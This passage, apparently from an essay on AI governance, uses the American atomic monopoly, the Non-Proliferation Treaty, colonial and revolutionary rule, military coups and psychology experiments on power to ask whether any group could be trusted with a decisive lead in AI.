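Some people wanted the United States to use force to stop other countries from building the bomb, which is the extreme version of step 6. Groves wrote in January 1946 that a truly realistic America would destroy the atomic facilities of any country it did not completely trust. In April 1948 Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador in London that the West should threaten to raze Soviet cities unless the Soviets left Berlin and eastern Germany.

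The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later led campaigns for nuclear disarmament, also supported threatening the Soviet Union with war. Between 1945 and 1948, he wanted an international authority to control atomic weapons and considered Baruch's offer generous. He usually argued that if the Soviets kept refusing it, the West should threaten war to make them accept. He hoped the threat would be enough but was prepared to fight if it was not. This position was more conditional than the one people often attribute to him, that he wanted to bomb the Soviet Union. He later denied having supported such a war, then acknowledged in a 1959 BBC interview that he had thought one might be necessary, and that nobody should make a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

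Russell was comparing a war in which one side had atomic bombs with a later one in which both did. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the first would kill 10 million people and the second 200 million. On deaths alone, the early war is better only if the later one is more than 5% likely. The later war has not happened, but that does not prove the chance was below 5%, since the world came close in 1962. Still, the early war would certainly have killed millions of people to prevent a war that might never have happened. A pivotal act that uses force has the same problem, because it would also rest on a forecast.

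### How long would the monopoly last?

The case for waiting, negotiating or attacking depended on when the Soviets would have a bomb. *How Long Until Armageddon?* (Gordin) and *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) contain many of the forecasts, which the table compares with the Franck committee's.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Franck committee | June 1945 | 1948 or 1949 |
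| Groves | September to November 1945 | Between 1950 and 1965 |
| Szilard | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| Compton | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 |
| CIA | August 1949 | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

Truman thought the Soviets would never build an atomic bomb, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. They tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the CIA had repeated its estimate of when they would have one.

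Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to make worse forecasts of when the Soviet Union would have the bomb. Groves knew that the United States and its partners controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, and he thought the ruined Soviet economy could not build the necessary industry. Shortages did slow the Soviets. But Groves did not allow for Stalin's willingness to put the bomb ahead of his people's basic needs, and he seems to have ignored what Soviet spies had learned from the Manhattan Project. The forecasters kept saying "five years" as the years passed, without always specifying whether they meant a first test or a usable stockpile.

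There was good evidence that the estimates were wrong. In 1947 an informant at a chemical works in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that it was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium to the Soviet Union every month. The United States made three to five tons a year, and calcium that pure could only be for extracting uranium. CIA analysts calculated that the Soviets might be producing 60 tons of uranium metal a month. They rejected the result because pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviets had too little ore.

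*The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton 2013) contrasts this failure with the successful wartime effort against Germany. After the war the US government broke up its atomic intelligence organisation and was slow to rebuild it, because officials thought they had years to spare. The Americans had overestimated Germany when they were afraid of losing, and they underestimated the Soviet Union once they were ahead. Both mistakes supported what they were already doing. The Americans wrongly believed they knew where the Soviet Union stood, a case that economists' and philosophers' models of AI races usually leave out. Those models usually assume that developers either know where their rivals stand or know that they don't.

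### What did the monopoly achieve, and what limited it?

Japan surrendered six days after the second bomb, though historians still argue about how much was due to the bombs and how much to the Soviet Union's entry into the war. The United States gained surprisingly little from being the only nuclear power. It could not make the Soviets accept Baruch's plan or loosen their hold on Eastern Europe. Communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviets blockaded West Berlin. A threat to destroy Moscow over road access to Berlin would have been hard to believe. The bomb may have discouraged an attack on Western Europe, but CIA analysts thought at the time that the Soviets were unlikely to launch one.

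This counts against the strong form of premise 2, since even a monopoly on the atomic bomb did not let the United States dominate a determined rival. One reason was that the Americans had few bombs. They had nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in 1948. In April 1947 Lilienthal, by then in charge of the atomic programme, told Truman that none was assembled and ready to use. In May 1949 a military committee studied a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities and concluded that the bombing would not by itself defeat the Soviet Union or stop its army from overrunning Western Europe.

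Allies and voters limited Truman too. American bombers needed British bases, Britain had a formal veto over using the bomb until January 1948, and Western Europeans would have suffered most from Soviet retaliation. Americans wanted their soldiers home, and the armed forces shrank from 12 million people to about 1.5 million in two years.

Truman's conscience also seems to have mattered. On 10 August 1945 he told his cabinet that he had halted the atomic bombing because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1950 he publicly rejected preventive war as a weapon of dictators. America had about 300 bombs by then and the Soviets only a handful, so a shortage of bombs can't fully explain his restraint. But the United States had destroyed two cities under his presidency, and he never promised not to use the bomb again.

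The record therefore gives some support to the case from good intentions. Many leaders would have behaved worse than Truman did, and Stalin might well have been one of them. But practical limits also restrained Truman. He would have needed more bombs, willing allies and a public prepared for another war to try to rule the world, and nobody can say what he or his successors would have done with all three.

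### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

By 1964 the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had tested atomic bombs. Many governments expected dozens more countries to follow, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was their attempt to prevent that. It allows nuclear weapons only to states that had tested one before 1967, namely those four and the United States. All other members promise never to acquire them, and in return get help with civilian nuclear power. Under Article VI, every member must also pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

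The treaty has probably helped limit the number of nuclear states. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 in the 1970s, and today there are nine. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The nuclear states have done much less to keep their side of the bargain. The world had nearly 40,000 warheads in 1968 and about 70,000 in 1986. It now has about 12,000, mainly because the Cold War ended and the two largest powers negotiated cuts with each other. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026, and China is expanding its arsenal. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must both negotiate on disarmament and conclude those negotiations. None of the five has set a date for giving up all its nuclear weapons.

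Article VI has no deadline and no penalty. The other members had one source of leverage, because the treaty would run for only 25 years before they voted on extending it. In 1995 they agreed to extend it forever, mostly in exchange for further promises. The founders of Intelsat, by contrast, had to replace their temporary agreement with a permanent one, and the United States lost its majority. Countries that accept second place in AI in return for a share of the benefits would do better with a fixed date than with a promise to negotiate.

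### How far does the comparison go?

People who call for a Manhattan Project for AI take as their model a state project to build one weapon for one purpose. But private companies lead in AI, and they sell it to more than a billion people for almost every purpose. Governments could restrict access to the bomb without disrupting much of the economy, but to ban dangerous AI, they would have to separate it from technology that businesses use every day. Zaidi and Dafoe add that limits on AI are harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons, and that people may find AI's dangers harder to believe because nothing like Hiroshima has made them obvious.

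Uranium also gave the Americans something physical to control. AI's nearest equivalent is advanced chips, which only a few factories can make. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (Signore Galilei, 2026) suggests that partial, targeted controls may be more feasible than a monopoly. But chips go to thousands of customers, and a finished model is only a file. Stalin needed four years and a new industry to use the bomb designs his spies stole, while someone who steals an AI model needs only enough chips to run it.

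These differences suggest that an AI monopoly would be shorter than the American nuclear monopoly, but others suggest that it could be more dangerous while it lasted. AI helps to design its successors, unlike an atomic bomb. A country that can reliably retaliate with nuclear weapons also gains little from having more of them, so the Soviets could deter the United States long before they had as many weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would similarly stop being useful. A country with a large lead in AI might also be able to produce its own weapons, soldiers and intelligence officers without asking allies for bases or voters to accept conscription, as Truman had to.

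## What have people done with power they claimed for the good of others?

Truman did not try to rule the world with the atomic bomb, but practical limits make it hard to tell how much his intentions mattered. Many people have taken exceptional power by promising to use it for the good of the people they would rule. Their records bear on premise 3, the claim that a particular group would use a lead in AI better than its rivals.

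Famous cases can't show how often rulers break a promise to use power for the good of others, because people mostly remember the cases that ended badly. As an invented example, suppose 100 rulers make this promise and 80 keep it. If historians write about 15 of the 20 failures and only 8 of the 80 successes, readers will see 15 failures in 23 cases and think that about 65% of such promises fail, when the true figure is 20%.

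Individual cases can still show how a promise failed or held. Five questions make them easier to compare:

- What good did the holder of power promise?
- Who judged whether the holder had delivered it?
- Did the power have a fixed end?
- Could the governed remove the holder?
- What happened?

### Leopold's Congo

In 1876 King Leopold II of Belgium invited explorers and geographers to Brussels and founded an association that was supposed to bring science to central Africa and end the slave trade there. At the Berlin Conference of 1884 to 1885, the European powers and the United States promised to look after the "moral and material well-being" of the region's people. Around the same time, most of them recognised Leopold's association as the government of the Congo. No Congolese took part in the conference. Leopold ruled the new state personally, so the Belgian parliament had no say in it.

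Leopold II claimed all the land in the Congo that Africans were not visibly occupying, and later its rubber and ivory. His soldiers and company agents took hostages and killed people in villages that did not deliver enough rubber. Soldiers cut off hands to prove they had not wasted their cartridges. Nobody took a census, so estimates of how many people died or were never born because of his rule range from about one million to ten million or more.

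For years Leopold himself judged whether he was keeping his promise. When missionaries complained, he set up a commission to protect the Congolese in 1896, but its six members lived far from the main rubber districts and it met only twice. Outsiders eventually exposed him. Edmund Morel, a shipping clerk, noticed that ships came from the Congo full of rubber and ivory and went back carrying mostly guns and ammunition, and he concluded that nobody was paying the workers. In 1904 the British consul Roger Casement published a report with witnesses' accounts. Leopold appointed his own inquiry, which largely confirmed Casement's report. Belgium annexed the Congo in 1908 and awarded Leopold 50 million francs in gratitude for his sacrifices.

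Leopold probably wanted a profitable colony from the start, though many sincere opponents of slavery believed him when he claimed humanitarian aims. If profit was his goal all along, we can learn little from his case about whether power corrupts good people, but it shows how long a false humanitarian claim can last when the person making it also controls the evidence.

### India and the "sacred trust"

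The philosopher John Stuart Mill was more sincere. He worked for 35 years for the East India Company, which governed much of India until 1858. In *On Liberty* (1859) he argued for individual freedom but made an exception for peoples he called barbarians. He thought despotism was a legitimate way to rule them "provided the end be their improvement" and it did improve them. *Benevolent Autocrats* (Easterly, 2011) quotes the passage to show how easily even a radical could justify colonial rule.

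A despot who means well but achieves nothing would fail Mill's second condition, but Mill did not let the despot's subjects judge whether it had been met. He thought British politicians knew too little about India and preferred the East India Company's experts. In 1858 he wrote the Company's petition against being abolished.

British rule in India did poorly by the standard of improvement. Its defenders can point to railways, courts and the ban on burning widows. But about 5 to 10 million people died in the famine of 1876 to 1878, while merchants kept exporting grain and the viceroy, Lord Lytton, told officials to limit spending on relief. Another 2 to 3 million died in the Bengal famine of 1943. Income per person barely grew in the last half-century of British rule, and fewer than one in five Indians could read when it ended. Nobody knows how India would have fared under its own rulers,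 though it has had no famine on that scale since independence.

By the 1930s, Indians could vote for some provincial governments, but not for the central government. In 1939 the viceroy took India into the Second World War without consulting its elected politicians. Britain had promised in 1917 to develop self-government gradually, but it did not set a date for leaving until February 1947, when it could no longer afford to stay.

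After the First World War, the victors added outside oversight. The League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, placed former German and Ottoman territories under countries such as Britain, France and South Africa. Its covenant called the well-being of their inhabitants "a sacred trust of civilisation". A commission in Geneva questioned the governing countries every year, but it could not inspect a territory or dismiss its rulers. Inhabitants had to send complaints about their government through that same government. Iraq was the only one of these territories to become independent under the League, in 1932, and Britain kept air bases there. South Africa kept control of South West Africa, now Namibia, until 1990.

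### Two revolutionary governments

France's Committee of Public Safety had better safeguards on paper than any colonial government. The National Convention, the elected assembly, created it in April 1793, when France faced invasion and civil war. The Committee's powers expired after a month unless the Convention voted to renew them.

The Committee of Public Safety promised to save the French republic, and there is a good case that it did. It organised mass conscription, and by the summer of 1794 French armies were driving the invaders back. But revolutionary courts had by then sentenced about 17,000 people to death, and many more had died in prison or without a trial. Executions in Paris sped up just as the military danger receded. A law of June 1794 took away defendants' right to a lawyer, and over the next seven weeks the Paris court sent more than 1,300 people to the guillotine.

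The Convention could have dismissed the Committee in any month, but voting against it became dangerous, especially after the execution of Georges Danton, a leading deputy and former member of the Committee. The deputies arrested Maximilien Robespierre, the Committee's best-known member, on 27 July 1794, largely because many of them feared they would be executed next.

The Bolsheviks seized power in Russia in 1917 in the name of the workers and their elected councils, the soviets. They let an election for a Constituent Assembly go ahead and won about a quarter of the vote. The Assembly met for one day in January 1918 before the Bolsheviks closed it. Lenin argued that the party lists were out of date and that soviets were a higher form of democracy. But when rival socialists won elections to many city soviets that spring, the Bolsheviks dissolved several of those soviets too.

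In March 1921 sailors at the Kronstadt naval base, who had been among the revolution's strongest supporters, demanded new soviet elections with a secret ballot. The Red Army crushed their revolt. In the same month the Communist Party banned organised factions among its own members, some of whom wanted trade unions to run industry. Leon Trotsky told the party congress that the party had to maintain its dictatorship even when this clashed with the workers' passing moods. In 1904 he had criticised Lenin's model of the party, warning that a central committee would replace the party and a dictator would then replace the committee. Stalin later used the ban on factions against Trotsky.

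The Bolsheviks' claim was especially hard to test because the party said it knew the workers' real interests. If workers voted for somebody else, the party could treat the vote as a sign that they did not yet understand those interests. Each group that might have corrected the party therefore lost the power to do so, first the voters, then the soviets and finally the party's own members.

### People who gave power back

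In the early Roman republic, a consul could name a dictator to deal with an emergency. The dictator could hold power for at most six months and was expected to resign when the job was done. According to tradition, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC, defeated an invading army and went home after about two weeks. The historian Livy, who tells the story, lived four centuries later and liked moral examples, but the Romans did appoint dictators dozens of times over some 300 years, and none of them kept the office for good.

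The Roman dictatorship changed once generals had armies that depended on them for land and pay. Lucius Cornelius Sulla marched on Rome and became dictator with no time limit in 82 BC. He had many of his enemies killed, rewrote the constitution and then resigned. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, and a group of senators murdered him a few weeks later.

The Allies promised to end the American occupation of Japan, which lasted from 1945 to 1952, once Japan had disarmed and its people had freely established a peaceful government, but they set no date. General Douglas MacArthur had enormous power, and his staff drafted a new constitution in about a week. Women gained the vote, and millions of tenant farmers got land. The Japanese could not dismiss MacArthur, but President Truman could, and did in 1951 over the war in Korea. The United States also had selfish reasons to leave. The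 occupation was expensive, and American leaders wanted a willing ally against the Soviet Union. The United States kept military bases in Japan, and it governed Okinawa until 1972.

Portugal's officers came closer to breaking their promise. They overthrew a dictatorship on 25 April 1974 and promised that voters would elect a constituent assembly within a year. By early 1975 radical officers had gained influence and wanted to lead a socialist revolution. They encouraged undecided people to cast blank ballots, which would have suggested that the country was not ready for parties. The election took place exactly a year after the coup, and about 92% of voters took part. Only about 7% of the ballots were blank or spoiled, and the two largest moderate parties won 64% between them. This gave the radicals' opponents a strong claim to speak for the country, and moderate officers defeated the radicals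 that November. But a military council could still strike down laws until 1982.

The last case involves much less power. The internet needs a master list of top-level domains, such as the country codes at the end of web addresses. ICANN, a Californian non-profit, managed the list under a contract with the US government, which had to approve every change. The government said in 1998 that it meant to give up this role within about two years, but did so only on 1 October 2016. In the meantime, other governments pressed to move the job to the United Nations, especially after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. The United States refused to hand its role to another government or group of governments. It waited for a plan that let companies, technical experts, governments and users jointly remove ICANN's directors.

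### What differed?

| Case | Promised good | Who judged | Fixed end | Could the governed remove the holder? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congo, 1885–1908 | An end to slavery | Leopold, until outsiders investigated | No | No | Forced labour and mass death; Belgium took over |
| British India, to 1947 | Improvement | British officials and politicians | Only from 1947 | No | Some reforms, repeated famines, then independence |
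| Committee of Public Safety | Saving the republic | The Convention | One month, renewable | Through deputies, at great risk | Victories abroad, terror at home, overthrow |
| Bolshevik rule | Power for the workers | The party | No | No | A one-party state for seven decades |
| Early Roman dictators | Ending an emergency | The dictator and fellow nobles | Six months | No | They resigned, until generals had their own armies |
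| Occupation of Japan | Peace and democracy | The Allies, mainly the US | A condition, no date | No | Sovereignty in 1952; US bases stayed |
| Portugal's officers | Democracy | Voters, from 1975 | An election within a year | Increasingly, from 1976 | Elected government; the military council ended in 1982 |
| US control of internet naming | A stable internet | The US government | Contract expiry, often extended | No, but they could build a rival system | Handover in 2016, 16 years late |

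A fixed time limit helped but did not guarantee a good outcome. The Committee of Public Safety went badly despite having the shortest term in the table. The occupation of Japan ended even though no end date had been set. In some of the cases that went well, the governed had no formal way to remove those in power.

In each of those cases, though, someone besides the power holder had independent power and a reason to use it. Early Roman dictators commanded citizens who wanted to go home, and other nobles expected their own turn in high office. MacArthur answered to a president, who answered to voters. Portugal's radicals faced rival officers and popular parties. The US government knew that other countries could stop using its list if they lost patience.

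Some of these holders also had little to gain by keeping power. The United States had more to gain from a friendly Japan than from an occupied one, and a list of domains is useful only while everyone accepts it. A group with a decisive strategic advantage in AI might face neither pressure, since it could gain enormously from keeping power and have little need for anyone's cooperation.

These eight cases were picked partly because they ended differently, so they can suggest causes but cannot test them. To test causes, researchers need lists that include the forgotten cases.

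### Coups that promise elections

Soldiers who overthrow an elected government often say they are saving democracy. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, calls a coup "promissory" if its leaders present it as a defence of democracy and publicly promise elections when they take power. In Bermeo's supplementary list of successful coups in democracies from 1958 to 2014, 7 of the 21 coups before 1989 were promissory, compared with 11 of the 13 after 1989.

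Bermeo then follows 12 promissory coups between 1990 and 2012, apparently counting one in Fiji that the list classifies differently. In Haiti the coup leaders never held the election they had promised, and a foreign intervention restored the elected president. Elections eventually followed the other coups. Honduras took five months, while Gambia, Pakistan and Fiji each took more than six years to hold an acceptable election. The people behind the coups, or their favoured candidates, won half of the elections that Western observers accepted. Civil and political rights improved substantially after only one of the 12 coups, Lesotho's.

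One in 12 is a very poor record, and this count avoids the bias towards famous disasters. But Bermeo counts only coups against democracies, which had the most to lose, so the list excludes Portugal's coup, which overthrew a dictatorship. Some of these democracies were already in trouble and might have declined without a coup.

*Putsch for Democracy* (Goemans and Marinov, 2008) is more encouraging. It finds that most successful coups between 1991 and 2001 led to competitive elections within five years, whereas the vast majority of earlier ones kept the coup leaders in power. This is compatible with the previous finding, because a country can hold an election and still be less free than before. Goemans and Marinov attribute the change to outside pressure after the Cold War rather than to better intentions among soldiers.

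Recent events fit that explanation. Africa had eleven coups between 2020 and 2025, according to *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026). From 2002 to 2020, the median coup leader transferred power after 22 days. Since then, leaders in Chad and Gabon have held elections to entrench themselves, and the paper finds that none of the other coups has led back to civilian rule. Many coup leaders no longer promise to restore it.

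According to allAfrica's *Mali*, Assimi Goïta promised to hand power in Mali to civilians by June 2022. He instead cut ties with France and turned to Russia, which left him with less to fear from Western disapproval. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger all extended their military leaders' terms in 2025 without elections. Burkina Faso then dissolved its political parties in January 2026, according to International IDEA's *Engaging with Sahelian Transitions* (2026). Guinea did hold an election in December 2025, which the coup leader won.

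Many people supported these takeovers for understandable reasons. In surveys across 39 African countries, 66% rejected military rule, but 54% would accept a military takeover if elected leaders abused their power. Yekple and Mitkov find that most supporters want the soldiers to remove a bad leader and then leave. Mali now bans opposition protests, though Yekple and Mitkov cite research suggesting that coups lead to democracy mainly when large protests accompany them, because the new rulers then have reason to fear the public.

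### Does it matter who the autocrat is?

Some rulers ask people to judge them by prosperity rather than elections. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, tested whether individual leaders affect growth by studying 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. Economic trouble can bring down a government, so an ordinary change of leader does not show whether the leader caused the trouble. The timing of these deaths, however, was more or less random.

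Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before each death with the five years after. The calculation works roughly as follows:

1. Growth in these countries typically varies by about 6 percentage points from year to year. By chance alone, the difference between two five-year averages should have a variance of 2 × 6² ÷ 5, or 14.4.
2. Around leaders' deaths, the variance was 31% higher, an excess of about 4.5.
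3. Each comparison involves two leaders, so each accounts for about half the excess, or 2.2.
4. The square root of 2.2 is about 1.5. A leader one standard deviation above average, which means better than about five in six, therefore adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth.

The figure was 2.1 points for autocrats, while Jones and Olken could detect no effect for democratic leaders. The effects were strongest among autocrats who ruled without political parties or a legislature. China's economic output per person grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% a year afterwards.

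This supports part of premise 3, since it seems to matter who holds unchecked power. But the average change in growth after a leader's death was almost exactly zero. Some countries lost a good leader and others a bad one, so the study is no evidence that an unchecked leader will be good.

### Can anyone recognise a good autocrat?

Easterly shows that the usual case for benevolent autocrats is misleading because it starts from successes such as Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and China. Nine of the ten developing countries that grew fastest between 1960 and 2008 were autocracies, but that was only about 10% of the 89 autocracies in the developing world, compared with one of the 13 democracies, or 8%. All ten of the worst failures were also autocracies.

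Here the bias towards famous cases makes autocracy look better than it is, because its successes get more coverage than its failures. Easterly counted an average of about 42,000 *New York Times* articles on each highly successful autocracy, but fewer than 6,000 on each of the worst failures.

Luck can also be mistaken for a leader's effect on growth. Easterly simulated growth figures in which leaders had no effect, then calculated average growth under each one. In one dataset, the standard deviation of these averages was 2.9 percentage points across simulated autocrats, compared with 3.3 across real ones. Chance can produce such large differences because most autocrats rule too briefly for good and bad years to cancel out.

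Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, looked for autocrats with unusually good or bad economic growth in 133 countries between 1858 and 2010. If leaders made no difference, growth would by chance look significantly better than average under about 2.5% of autocrats and significantly worse under another 2.5%, or about 17 of the 661 autocrats in each case. Growth looked significantly better under about 22 (3.3%), which is close enough to 17 to be luck, but significantly worse under about 45 (6.8%).

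The method attributes to a ruler everything that happens during their time in power. Some of the 45 may just have happened to govern countries with wars or failing industries. Rizio and Skali also compared growth before and after each of these autocrats took over. The apparently good ones mostly took over when growth was already under way, whereas growth fell significantly after the bad ones took power.

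Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to estimate each leader's contribution to economic growth, after allowing for regional trends, the country's record under other leaders and random variation. For 602 of 646 leaders, they could not distinguish the contribution from zero. Autocrats were no more likely than democrats to be among the exceptions. Seretse Khama of Botswana, who faced regular multi-party elections, had the best estimate. General Raoul Cédras, whose 1991 coup in Haiti is on Bermeo's list of promissory coups, had the most significant negative estimate, though foreign sanctions against his government caused much of the economic damage.

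### Singapore and the case for developmental autocracy

Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990, stands out even by this demanding test. Easterly and Pennings credit him with about 2.1 percentage points of extra growth a year, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 3.5. Over 30 years, 2.1 points a year would make a country nearly 90% richer than it would otherwise have been. Most Singaporeans moved into decent public housing, and the government became one of the least corrupt in the world. Lee argued that a developing country needs discipline more than democracy.

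Defenders of developmental autocracy, in which a government restricts political competition to modernise the economy, can cite Singapore in response to the statistics. They recommend only capable, honest governments that can plan for decades without pleasing voters or lobbies, so in their view the average dictator's record is irrelevant. The economist Gary Becker, whom Easterly quotes, thought visionary leaders could achieve more under autocracy because legislatures, courts and the press could not hold them back, though he accepted that bad leaders could also do more harm. Defenders can add that growth figures are so noisy that many good autocrats must be among the 602 leaders whose effects nobody can detect.

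The last point is correct, but it also means that people choosing a ruler cannot tell which autocrats are good, even after several years of results. Lee was also more restrained than the argument suggests. His government jailed opponents without trial and sued critics for defamation, but it also held regular elections and actually counted the votes. It depended on foreign companies that could move to another port if officials became corrupt or broke contracts. Rizio and Skali describe a model by Timothy Besley and Masayuki Kudamatsu in which autocracies grow well when a powerful group inside the regime can remove a leader who performs badly. In that model, prosperity comes from the leader's fear of losing office and does not require benevolence.

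In November 1965, three months after Singapore became independent, Joseph Mobutu seized power in the former Belgian Congo, saying he needed five years to repair what the politicians had ruined. Like Singapore's government, he promised order and development and had the support of Western governments. He stayed in power until 1997 and amassed a fortune of around $5 billion, while the average income in his country fell by at least half.

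## Does holding power change people who mean well?

Joseph Mobutu and Lee Kuan Yew both promised order and development, but only Lee delivered them. Mobutu's record does not show whether power corrupted him or he had meant to enrich himself all along. If he began with good intentions and power corrupted him, it could also corrupt a developer who sincerely wants to use advanced AI for everyone's benefit.

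The historian Lord Acton wrote in 1887 that power tends to corrupt. He could have been right for any of four reasons:

- Power changes its holder, so that a decent person becomes selfish or careless in office.
- Power attracts people who want it, so that an ambitious successor replaces a decent founder.
- Power removes outside pressure. The holder's character stays the same, but nobody can refuse or punish them any more.
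- The holder was never as impartial as they believed, and power gives their bias a larger effect.

These explanations call for different precautions. Choosing leaders more carefully would help if the problem is ambitious successors, but not much if power changes whoever holds it. If outside pressure keeps leaders decent, preserving that pressure matters more than finding the right leader. And if people misjudge their own fairness, a group's sincere belief that it can be trusted is weak evidence even before it has any power.

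### Remembering power

Researchers can rule out the effect of ambition by handing out power at random, but for years most only asked people to imagine having it. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, Galinsky, Magee and colleagues (2006) asked some participants to write about a time they had power over someone, and others about a time someone had power over them. In one experiment, the participants then drew a letter E on their own foreheads. Those who had written about having power were more likely to draw it so that it read correctly from their own point of view but backwards to anyone facing them.

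In another experiment, 42 students read about a colleague who had a bad meal at a restaurant a friend had recommended. The colleague then emailed the friend that it was "marvelous, just marvelous". The students knew this was sarcasm, but the friend did not. When asked how sincere the friend would find the message, students who had written about having power gave an average rating of 3.74, against 4.84 for the others. The students who had written about power seemed to forget that the friend lacked their knowledge. The difference was large, at 0.77 standard deviations, but with so few students it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 1.41.

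The restaurant result did not replicate in Many Labs 3, a 2016 project that repeated well-known psychology experiments at many sites. Among 2,969 people, the two averages were 3.75 and 3.80, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations, and only one of about twenty samples showed a significant effect. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records this as a failed replication. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the forehead experiment and got an odds ratio of 0.85, with a range of 0.55 to 1.33. A ratio of 1 would mean that remembering power made no difference.

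Lammers and colleagues defend the method of asking people to recall having had power. They find that its effect depends on how easily people can do this, which varies between groups and could explain some failed replications. That may be true, but the head of an AI company has power regardless of how easily they can recall having it.

Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and go along with it. Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues tested this with 1,632 people in *The problem of demand effects in power studies* (2021) by comparing remembered power with actual control over resources. According to their data page, *Power Manipulation Methods and Demand Effects*, power made people take more risks when the choice had no consequences, but had no significant effect on two measures with real consequences. Experiments on imagined power are therefore poor evidence that power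 changes anyone.

### Giving students real power

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, recruited 478 business students in Switzerland and randomly made 162 of them leaders, each with either one follower or three. The leaders decided how much real money they and their followers would earn. By default, a leader got 220 points and each follower 190. A leader could give up 10 points to help the followers, or take 50 extra points at a total cost to the followers of 60. Some leaders could also take 150 extra points, which cost the followers 180.

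In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues later used the same design at another European university and analysed 149 leaders. The table shows how many leaders in each study took extra money at their followers' expense.

| Leader's power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 follower, 3 options | 39% | 24% |
| 3 followers, 3 options | 61% | 26% |
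| 1 follower, 4 options | 59% | 53% |
| 3 followers, 4 options | 78% | 47% |

Having more options made leaders more selfish in both studies, but having more followers did so only in the first. Giurge and colleagues also tested their leaders' moral reasoning before the decision. Leaders with three followers scored about 7 points lower on a 100-point scale, which suggests that power affected how they thought, even though they did not take more.

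Leaders may simply have responded to a larger gain and to harm spread more thinly, without power changing their character. The fourth option tripled what a leader could gain, and three followers shared the 60-point loss, so each lost 20 points instead of 60. This explanation would not be reassuring about AI, since whoever controlled it could gain enormously while spreading the harm over millions of people.

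Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment comes closer to the case of people who mean well. Before anyone knew who would lead, the participants said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% chose the selfish option. The researchers then appointed 168 leaders, who made decisions in 15 rounds. Each began with one follower. Seventy-two of them, chosen at random, got two more followers after five rounds and access to the most lucrative option after ten.

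Among the leaders who had rejected the selfish option beforehand, 81% of those with extra power took it at least once in the last ten rounds, compared with 53% of the others. About 52% of those with extra power took it at least half the time, compared with 20% of the others.

The researchers assigned extra power at random, so the gap between the groups is good evidence that more power led to more selfish choices. But more than half of the leaders without extra power also broke the standard they had just endorsed. They may simply have overestimated themselves rather than been corrupted.

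### Does good character protect people?

Bendahan and colleagues had measured honesty with a personality questionnaire some weeks earlier. Honest leaders made fewer selfish choices at the start, but the researchers found no sign that honesty protected them when their power grew. Extra power had the strongest effect on leaders with high testosterone. Mead and colleagues (2018) suggest that narcissism, particularly a sense of entitlement, may link high testosterone to this effect.

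*Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) reports a more hopeful result. In a survey of 173 working adults, feeling powerful was associated with more selfish behaviour among people with a weak moral identity and less among people with a strong one. Moral identity is how central being a moral person is to someone's view of themselves.

DeCelles and colleagues then had 102 students write about either a time when they felt powerful or an ordinary day. Each student could take up to ten points from a shared pool, which would run out if people took too much. Those who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one about 5.5. The researchers think power makes people with a strong moral identity more alert to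 moral questions and people with a weak one less alert.

If DeCelles and colleagues are right, power brings out the character people already have, and it makes sense to look for a leader with the right character. *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review, allows that power can profoundly change people and can also free them to express who they are. But the students in DeCelles and colleagues' experiment only remembered having power, a method with a poor record, and a survey cannot show what caused what. The evidence that honesty gives no protection comes from leaders who had real power and money.

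Either way, researchers assessed the participants' characters with questionnaires that the participants had little reason to fake. Someone who hoped to control advanced AI would have a strong reason to give admirable answers, and might believe them.

The leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' experiments were about 21 years old, earned at most $98, and were anonymous to their followers. A famous executive has a reputation to lose, so the experiments may exaggerate how selfishly such a person would behave. But they may also understate it, because nobody had flattered these students for years, and none of them could tell themselves that the safety of the world depended on their staying in charge. The students also never had to decide whether to give up their power. We therefore cannot use the experiments to estimate how likely the head of an AI laboratory is to abuse power, but they show that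 people can sincerely endorse a standard and break it soon afterwards.

### Why each side thinks it is fair

The evidence that people misjudge their own fairness is firmer. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments based on a real lawsuit over a road accident in Texas. Researchers randomly assigned people to be the plaintiff or the defendant, gave both sides the same documents, and asked them to negotiate a settlement. They also asked each person to predict what a judge had awarded, and paid them for accuracy. Plaintiffs still predicted much higher awards than defendants did.

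In one version, some people learned which side they were on only after reading the documents. They failed to reach a settlement 6% of the time, compared with 28% for those who had known from the start. This suggests that knowing their role changed what people noticed in the evidence, and that they were not just arguing for their side.

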